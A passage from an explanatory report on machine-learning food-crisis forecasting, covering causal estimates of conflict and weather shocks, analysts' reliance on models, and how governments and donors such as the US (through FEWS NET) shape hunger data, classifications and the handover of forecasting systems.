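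The researchers also estimated causes separately. They defined a shock as a month in which an input was at least one standard deviation worse than usual for that district, then asked how much the shock raised the chance of Crisis three months later. A plain comparison would mislead, since places with more conflict also differ in other ways. They therefore trained one model to predict the outcome with and without a shock ($\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$) and another to predict the chance $e$ of a shock from the surrounding conditions. With $D=1$ for a month with a shock and $Y=1$ if Crisis followed, the estimated effect is the average over all records of

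$$\mu_1-\mu_0+\frac{D\,(Y-\mu_1)}{e}-\frac{(1-D)(Y-\mu_0)}{1-e}$$

The last two terms correct the outcome model's mistakes. Suppose the model predicts Crisis after 32% of shocks and 30% of other months, an effect of 2 percentage points. If Crisis followed 35% of shocks and a fifth of months have shocks, the correction adds $0.2\times 0.03/0.2$, or 3 points, which raises the estimate to 5 points. The method gives the right answer if either model is correct, provided the researchers have measured everything that affects both the shock and the outcome.

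Deciding what to adjust for takes judgement. The researchers adjusted for weather when estimating the effect of conflict, but did not adjust for conflict when estimating the effect of weather, because drought may cause fighting, which would then be part of drought's effect. They also controlled for country, year and month, so that they compared each place mainly with itself.

| Input | Weight in the forecasts | Effect of a shock on the chance of Crisis (IPC/CH) |
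|---|---|---|
| Food price level | Highest | None detectable |
| INFORM Risk Index | Second highest | Cannot be estimated |
| National total of people displaced by conflict | Highest of the conflict inputs | Cannot be estimated |
| Annual rainfall | High | +1.9 points (0.6 to 3.2) |
| Conflict events, ACLED | Among the lowest | +1.7 points (0.8 to 2.6) |
| Conflict events, UCDP | Among the lowest | +4.9 points (3.1 to 6.8) |

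Sudden food price spikes raised the chance of Crisis by 1.0 percentage point, although the price level had no detectable effect. A cause can be a weak predictor when a model is scored on how well it ranks areas by risk. A risk index that separates countries where 80% of areas are in Crisis from those where 10% are greatly improves the ranking, but a burst of fighting that raises one district's chance of Crisis from 40% to 45% barely changes its rank.

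The researchers acknowledge that the study's contrast between predictors and causes comes partly from its methods. SHAP gives more weight to stable inputs, while the causal method needs inputs that change. National displacement totals change once a year for a whole country, so the causal method has almost nothing left to compare after its controls and cannot estimate their effect. Mass displacement could still be a major cause of hunger.

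The measured effects are also fragile. The researchers report E-values, which measure how strongly a hidden factor would have to be linked to both the shock and the outcome to explain the whole effect. If $R$ is the ratio of the risk with a shock to the risk without, the E-value is $R+\sqrt{R(R-1)}$. Where half of areas are already in Crisis, a rise of 1.7 points gives $R=1.034$ and an E-value of about 1.2. A failing government, which makes both fighting and unpaid wages a little more likely, could be a hidden factor of that strength. The reported range is 1.2 to 1.4 on IPC/CH labels and 1.5 to 2.0 on FEWS NET labels, so calling the estimates moderately robust is generous.

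The two conflict databases also give very different effects. This may be largely because UCDP, the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, records only events with deaths, while ACLED also includes protests and other incidents. The outcome is a classification made by people who read conflict reports, so some of the effect may reflect their judgement. The results give agencies a reason to watch conflict closely even when its bar on the chart is short, but the figures are too uncertain to guide how a budget is divided.

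### Mismatches and over-reliance

*Responsibly developing data-driven models for humanitarian decision-making* (Roelvink, Liem and Comes, 2025) reports on a year of work with the IPC on how models affect its updates to hunger analyses. The Delft researchers studied how working groups decide and what information they need, then judged existing models against those needs. They found clear mismatches between what practitioners may need and how models are usually developed. General frameworks for responsible AI also fell short. The researchers want models that users can understand and act on, and that respect humanitarian values.

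The models described so far do not match analysts' work in several ways. Most predict whether a district will be in Crisis, while an IPC group has to estimate how many people are in each phase. A group may need to update the estimate for only one population, as it did for displaced people in Baidoa, but the models forecast for whole districts. Analysts also have to defend a figure to a ministry, and a probability with a bar chart gives them little to support it. Kenya's drought authority avoided some of these problems by designing its malnutrition tool with the modellers and building it on the authority's own data.

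Analysts might also trust a model too much. Roelvink and colleagues cite the Dutch child-benefit scandal and the American COMPAS system as cases where irresponsible use of automated advice harmed vulnerable people, but neither involved food security. None of the teams behind the deployments described here has published how often analysts changed a correct judgement to match a wrong forecast.

A team could measure this during shadow running. Each analyst writes down a phase before seeing the forecast and a final phase afterwards, and the team scores both once the outcome is known. The figures below are hypothetical and cover 200 districts.

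| First judgements | Districts | Analyst switched to the model's answer | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst right, model wrong | 30 | 12 | 12 new errors |
| Analyst wrong, model right | 24 | 18 | 18 errors corrected |
| Both right or both wrong | 146 | Not counted | None |

With the model, analysts got six more districts right overall, but they also gave up a correct judgement in 12 districts, 40% of the cases where the model was wrong. The team should look at those 12 districts first. If most had a failed data feed or an unfamiliar shock, a warning on the forecast might have been enough for analysts to keep their own answer.

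## What governments supply, permit and use

Analysts and models both depend on governments. Ministries collect much of the data, and officials decide whether a survey team may enter a district. Donor governments pay for most of the warning systems. Governments of the affected countries are the most likely to keep a forecast running after a research grant ends.

### Data that governments own

India collects extensive agricultural data, but a forecaster would struggle to use much of it. In *Unlocking AI's Potential in Agriculture*, Vedamurthy, Patil and colleagues (2026) checked the country's main public datasets against five conditions for working AI systems: prompt delivery, fine spatial detail, shared definitions, predictable access rules and checks in the field. No dataset met all five.

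| Data | Fault | Consequence for a forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Yields from the national crop insurance scheme | They often reach central systems several weeks after harvest | They come too late to use within the season |
| Soil test results | Farmers get a PDF card, and the portal offers no data file | Someone has to extract the figures with text-recognition software |
| Soil sampling grids and insurance areas | They share no area code | A program cannot join soil to yield |
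| Market prices | They appear daily, but states classify commodities differently | One crop can look like two |
| Satellite crop monitoring | Mostly only government agencies have access | Outside teams have to make their own crop maps |
| Farmer and land registries | Each state sets its own terms | A developer has to negotiate state by state |

A delay of several weeks is short compared with GDP figures that take two years, but India's main summer harvest begins around October, when farmers start sowing the winter crop. A winter forecast issued at sowing would therefore have to rely on the previous year's summer yields. Vedamurthy and colleagues attribute the delay partly to the lack of a single machine-readable record of which crop farmers have sown where.

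The missing area code causes errors that are harder to notice. Suppose 70% of an insurance area lies in a soil grid with 0.4% organic carbon and 30% lies in one with 0.8%. A modeller who weights the two by area gets 0.52%. If all the wheat grows in the smaller part, its soil has 0.8%, and the model learns the wrong relationship between soil and yield.

India is working on shared codes. By 2024–25, the national AgriStack programme had mapped 253 million plots and issued 60 million farmer IDs, and 19 states had joined. The codes should make it easier to link future soil, crop and insurance records, but they do little to link the old records needed to train a model. Since a yield model needs data from at least ten harvests, a team that depends on linked records could wait a decade.

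Access rules can improve sooner. In August 2023 the state of Telangana opened a data exchange with documented software interfaces, published prices and automatic usage logs. Developers still have to sign an agreement with the state, but they know the terms in advance.

Vedamurthy and colleagues conclude that data are holding back AI in Indian farming more than algorithms are. They did not train the same model on both the present data and repaired data, so nobody knows how much the faults reduce accuracy. The yield benchmark gives their view some support, because more complex models added little accuracy.

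### When a government rejects a classification

Governments are often reluctant to accept that a food crisis in their country is a famine, partly because they fear losing investment, according to NPR's *Whatever happened to the U.S. famine alert system that Trump shut down* (2026). They have some power over the finding because they take part in the IPC's working groups and validate the result.

Sudan's government suspended its participation in the IPC in December 2024, during its war with the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group. In a letter dated 23 December, the agriculture minister accused the IPC of issuing unreliable reports that undermined Sudan's sovereignty and dignity. The minister objected that the IPC's coming report lacked recent malnutrition data and an assessment of the summer crop, which the government considered a success, and doubted that the IPC could collect sound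 data in areas held by the paramilitaries. On 24 December, an independent committee that reviews the IPC's famine findings reported famine in five areas, including Zamzam, a camp for displaced people in Darfur. The IPC continued to classify Sudan, and in November 2025 it found famine in the cities of El Fasher and Kadugli.

The complaint about missing data had some basis, since few survey teams can work in a war zone, but the IPC's "reasonable evidence" rule allows for such gaps. The objection that the harvest was good is weaker, because grain in the east does not reach people in a besieged camp in Darfur. The government had also helped to cause the shortage of evidence by barring aid from the main border crossing between Chad and Darfur for about six months in 2024.

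In June 2021, during the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region, the IPC partners estimated that about 350,000 people in and around Tigray were in Catastrophe. The government did not endorse the analysis. Officials said that food shortages were not severe and that aid was getting through, and a foreign ministry spokesman rejected comparisons with the famine of 1984–85. Five years later the global count still has no comparable figure for Ethiopia, although the dispute may not be the only reason.

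On 30 November 2026 the UN's humanitarian office projected that 5.4 million people in government-controlled areas of Yemen would be in Crisis or worse between October and December, according to Xinhua's *Deadly hostilities uproot civilians, heighten food insecurity in Yemen* (2026). No recent analysis was available for the areas held by the Houthis, the armed movement that controls the capital, and the UN office did not say why.

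Readers easily miss such a gap in coverage. NPR reported that five million Yemenis, "nearly half of the country's population", were facing acute food insecurity. FAO (2026) gives the same number as 47% of the people in government-controlled areas, so the percentage is based on about 10.6 million people in a country of more than 35 million.

Withheld classifications also bias any model that trains on the published ones. Suppose that districts of a certain type have a true chance $p$ of Crisis. Let $a$ be the share of crises that end up in the published record and $b$ the share of calmer cases that do. The model then learns the probability

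$$\frac{p\,a}{p\,a+(1-p)\,b}$$

With $p = 0.6$, $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.9$, this comes to 45%. Among the districts that nobody classified, the true share in Crisis is

$$\frac{0.6\times 0.5}{0.6\times 0.5+0.4\times 0.1}\approx 88\%$$

If a government blocked the assessment and an agency turned to the model instead, the model would give a risk of 45% when the real risk was 88%. Testing the model on the published record would not reveal this error, because 45% is correct for that record. The team cannot estimate $a$ and $b$ from published classifications. It needs evidence that the government does not control, such as interviews with people who have fled across a border. It should also warn users that the model's probabilities are probably too low where access has closed.

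A model can still be useful without a government's agreement. FEWS NET's analysis does not need the consensus of national partners, and donors act on it. Colin Thomas-Jensen, a former adviser at USAID, then the US aid agency, told NPR that FEWS NET's maps helped the agency choose where to drop food from the air in Sudan's Nuba Mountains in 2024. But airdrops are a costly last resort, and most aid travels by road in lorries that need permits. The long IPC process involves officials in reaching a finding before anyone asks them for those permits. A forecast built abroad cannot do that, and a government that has rejected a committee's finding could easily reject a model's forecast.

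In Somalia, by contrast, the government publishes the model's results. The Somalia National Bureau of Statistics (2026) printed its own risk estimate in the same report as an IPC projection that 6 million people would be in Crisis or worse between April and June. The bureau can't dismiss the model as foreign interference, though a later government could stop publishing the results.

### FEWS NET and its funder

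FEWS NET can contradict the governments it reports on, but it depends on US funding. In December 2024 it issued an alert about a famine unfolding in North Gaza. The US ambassador to Israel, Jack Lew, called the alert irresponsible because it assumed that 65,000 to 75,000 people were still in the area. Lew put the number between 7,000 and 15,000. USAID, which paid for FEWS NET, asked it to withdraw the alert, and it did.

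The population figure alone doesn't settle whether there was a famine. A smaller population meets the famine threshold with fewer deaths, 2 a day among 10,000 people compared with 14 a day among 70,000, but the same food deliveries also provide more food per person. FEWS NET could have recalculated and published a corrected alert. Withdrawing the alert left users with no assessment from the network at the time.

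A month later the US government froze its foreign aid, and the whole system stopped.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late January 2025 | FEWS NET stops work and its website goes offline |
| June 2025 | The website returns, with a global update that looks ahead to September |
| July 2025 | Planned return of monthly reports, for selected countries only |
| Autumn 2025 | FEWS NET stops reporting on Gaza |
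| Summer 2026 | It stops reporting on Afghanistan, Somalia and Yemen |
| 14 August 2026 | Its brief on peak food needs leaves out all three countries |
| September 2026 | Date by which the State Department promised to resume reporting on the three |

FEWS NET (2025) described its return as the end of "a brief pause" and promised that its teams would work to fill the gaps in data collection. Some of those gaps are permanent, since no one can go back and interview a household about what it ate in March. Because of the two missed outlooks, the latest full set of maps was eleven months old by September 2025, and anyone who had issued forecasts in late 2024 for February or June had no maps for those months to score them against.

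The halt in 2026 was narrower, but it affected some of the hungriest countries. In June, FEWS NET had expected Yemen to account for over 10% of the 115 to 125 million people who would need food aid in December, and Afghanistan for 5% to 10%. Together that is at least 17 million people, not counting Somalia. *Statement From Dr. Rajiv J. Shah, President of The Rockefeller Foundation* puts the number of people expected to face a food crisis or worse that year in Yemen, Afghanistan and Somalia at 38.1 million. The UN figures that NPR quotes add up to only 25.5 million. Much of the difference probably comes from Yemen, where the UN figure leaves out the Houthi areas.

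The State Department told NPR that FEWS NET's coverage had always varied with "shifts in need, policy priorities, access, cost-efficiency, and other factors". The administration had cut aid to all three countries, and Jeremy Konyndyk, president of the aid group Refugees International and a former senior USAID official, believes it did not want its own system "documenting the damage of their own decisions". In January 2026 the US had frozen nearly all humanitarian aid to Somalia after accusing officials there of seizing food aid and destroying a warehouse. The World Food Programme had been feeding about 2 million Somalis a month with US support, but the number fell to 350,000, on half rations.

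Falling need does not explain the halt in Somalia, because the June outlook, FEWS NET's *Multiple areas across the south face a risk of Famine* (2026), warned of famine there if flooding was extreme. Lack of access is not a convincing reason either, since the IPC partners published Somali analyses in September and November. That leaves cost and policy priorities. Konyndyk's allegation is compatible with the second and fits the choice of countries, but it is an inference about motives from someone who opposes the cuts.

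Another explanation is that a government that no longer sends food to a country has less reason to pay for forecasts about it. Part of FEWS NET's job is to advise the US government on how much food to buy from American farmers and where to send it. In 2023 the government bought $2.1 billion worth, which helped to feed more than 45 million people. Under any of these explanations, coverage is likely to end where the US cuts its aid, and hunger is likely to rise in the same places, so the record available to modellers loses some of its worst cases.

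It is unclear whether reporting on the three countries resumed in September as promised, although FEWS NET was publishing on other countries, including Ethiopia, in November. The UN mentioned no recent analysis for Yemen's Houthi areas in its statement of 30 November, which suggests that reporting on Yemen resumed late or incompletely, though the UN office may have been counting only IPC analyses. FEWS NET's June figures did include those areas. Its estimate for Yemen was above 11.5 million people, more than the entire population the IPC covered in the government-controlled areas.

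An agency that relies on a single donor's system can protect itself cheaply by saving every release and naming a second source in advance. It then has to reset any trigger for the second source, as the Red Cross found in Somalia.

### Forecasts that governments took on

Shah wants the affected countries and communities to have the warning tools themselves, which would make them less vulnerable to decisions in Washington. But Michelle Jurkovich, who studies food aid policy at the University of Massachusetts Boston, told NPR that such systems lose credibility if governments can influence them, including where staff may collect data. India, Ethiopia and Kenya show how national ownership has worked so far, although none of the three cases concerns a famine classification.

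**India's monsoon forecasts.** Farmers who sow after an early shower can lose their seed if a dry spell follows. In 2025, India's agriculture ministry sent AI forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to about 38 million farmers in 13 states by text message, up to four weeks ahead.

Researchers led by the University of Chicago helped the ministry choose the models. They scored each model on how well it predicted the onset of the rains in past years, whereas weather models are usually compared on global averages of quantities such as temperature and pressure. They defined onset for farmers as the first substantial wet spell not followed by a long dry one. The forecast blended Google's NeuralGCM, an AI model from the European centre ECMWF and 125 years of Indian rainfall records. That year the monsoon arrived early in the south and then stalled for about three weeks. The forecasts predicted the pause,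 which is encouraging, but this is evidence from only one season.

The ministry then had its call centres phone farmers in Madhya Pradesh and Bihar, and between 31% and 52% reported changing a planting decision. There was no comparison group, and people may overstate how far they followed official advice. An earlier randomised trial of monsoon forecasts in 250 villages in Telangana provides stronger evidence. Farmers there planted less land when the forecast onset was later than they had expected, and spent more on inputs when it was earlier. Advice often goes unused, however. In a national sample of 3,600 farmers, 82% knew about India's soil health cards but only 48% followed the fertiliser rates printed on them, according to Vedamurthy and colleagues. More followed them when a field adviser explained the card.

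The monsoon service avoided most of the faults in India's farm data because it needed no yields, soil tests or plot codes. It used models from abroad and the national weather service's rainfall record. The ministry contributed farmers' phone numbers, a message system it already ran, and its authority. AIM for Scale, an initiative backed by the United Arab Emirates and the Gates Foundation, supported the outside work. It is too early to know how the service would fare without that support.

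**Ethiopia's wheat rust warnings.** Wheat rust is a fungal disease whose spores travel on the wind. The core of Ethiopia's warning service uses physical models of wind and infection, not machine learning. During the wheat season, Ethiopian field teams record where they find rust and send their reports by phone. The UK Met Office's dispersion model then calculates where the wind will carry spores from those fields over the coming days. A second model, from the University of Cambridge, checks whether temperature and moisture will let the spores infect the crop. Ethiopian researchers and officials turn the results into advice.

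The developers reported that officials used the forecasts in 2017 and 2018 to decide where to send limited fungicide stocks. Alerts went to about 10,000 government field advisers and 275,000 farmers. This evidence doesn't show how much wheat the service saved.

British aid and the Gates Foundation paid for much of the work, and from 2022 they funded a successor project that extended the approach to other countries in Africa and Asia. The service has therefore not had to run on Ethiopian money alone. The daily computing also depended on British institutions, so a ministry that took over the budget would still need an agreement with them or its own staff and computers.

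Ethiopia's government worked with foreign scientists on this rust forecast in the same years that it disputed the hunger figures for Tigray. A rust warning helps officials decide where to spray without suggesting that anyone is at fault, whereas a forecast of hunger during a war reflects on how the government is fighting it. Early cooperation on crop forecasts is therefore weak evidence that a ministry will publish an unwelcome hunger forecast.

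**Kenya's drought authority.** Kenya has the longest record of the three. Its drought monitoring in the dry counties expanded with major funding from a World Bank project that began in the 1990s and closed at the end of 2010. A severe drought struck in 2011, and that November the government created the National Drought Management Authority as a permanent body. Parliament passed a dedicated act for it in 2016. The authority publishes a monthly bulletin for each of 23 counties, which places the county in a phase such as normal, alert, alarm or emergency.

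Money is tied to part of this monitoring. The Hunger Safety Net Programme pays regular cash to poor households in the north and adds further households when the vegetation in their area becomes too sparse. It uses an index that compares the current greenness $x$ with the lowest and highest values on record for that place and time of year:

$$\text{VCI} = 100\times\frac{x - x_{\min}}{x_{\max}-x_{\min}}$$

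The authority classes a three-month average below 20 as severe drought. If greenness is 0.25 and the record runs from 0.20 to 0.50, the index is 17 and the extra payments are due. A county official can check the calculation by hand, but the rule is sensitive to faults in the data. A replacement satellite that read 0.04 too high would raise the index to 30, and the families would not get the extra payments.

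British aid paid for much of the cash programme at first, and the government later took over the regular payments in the original four counties. A university in Vienna ran one step of the code, processing the satellite images behind the index, while Kenya controlled the ground measurements, the rule and the decision.

The authority's legal status did not protect its data. The cut in monitoring sites that set back the child wasting models came in 2016, the year the authority's act passed. The act kept the authority in existence, but nothing appears to have required it to keep the same sites or to run the old and new ones at the same time.

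Somalia is trying to build a similar base of national data. In July 2026 its statistics bureau published the Somalia Comprehensive Food Security and Vulnerability Assessment (CFSVA) 2026, a survey that the bureau's director general presents as part of a "nationally led evidence base" for food policy. Such a survey could provide an independent check on the bureau's risk model, which has none where there are no IPC assessments.

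### What to agree before handing over a forecast

| Item | What the agreement should contain | Where the lack of it caused trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Data agreement | Release dates for each series, stable area codes, access to past versions, and notice before any change of sites or methods | Indian states with separate terms; Kenya's change of monitoring sites |
| Legal mandate | The body that issues the forecast, the dates on which it does so, and the officials who have to respond | Kenya's dry counties between the end of the World Bank project and the creation of the authority |
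| Budget line | Annual money for surveys, staff and computing, from a source that does not end with the project | FEWS NET in 2025 and 2026 |
| Trained staff | At least two people in the country who have run the whole forecast without help | Not yet tested in Ethiopia, where key steps ran in Britain |
| Right to publish | Publication on the fixed date without political approval, a public archive, and a rule that errors lead to a correction and not a withdrawal | FEWS NET's alert on North Gaza |

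A ministry can sign a data agreement in a few months, but getting a budget line is harder. Survey interviews cost far more than computing, so a finance ministry that agrees to pay only for "the AI system" leaves most of the cost unfunded. The team should estimate the cost of the surveys separately and ask which ones the government would keep funding if donors left.

The right to publish is the hardest to secure, because a government may agree to it in a calm year and regret it in a bad one. Two measures make the agreement harder to break. Sending each forecast to a regional body or a university abroad on the day of issue keeps a copy outside the ministry. Publishing every month, even when nothing is wrong, means that readers will notice if a map doesn't appear, whereas they wouldn't notice if officials held back an occasional warning.

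Before the outside partner leaves, it should switch off its own access for one full monthly run and let the ministry's staff do everything, from downloading the rainfall file to answering questions from the press. If a step fails, no one in the country has yet taken it over, and the partner can fix that while it still has the staff and money.
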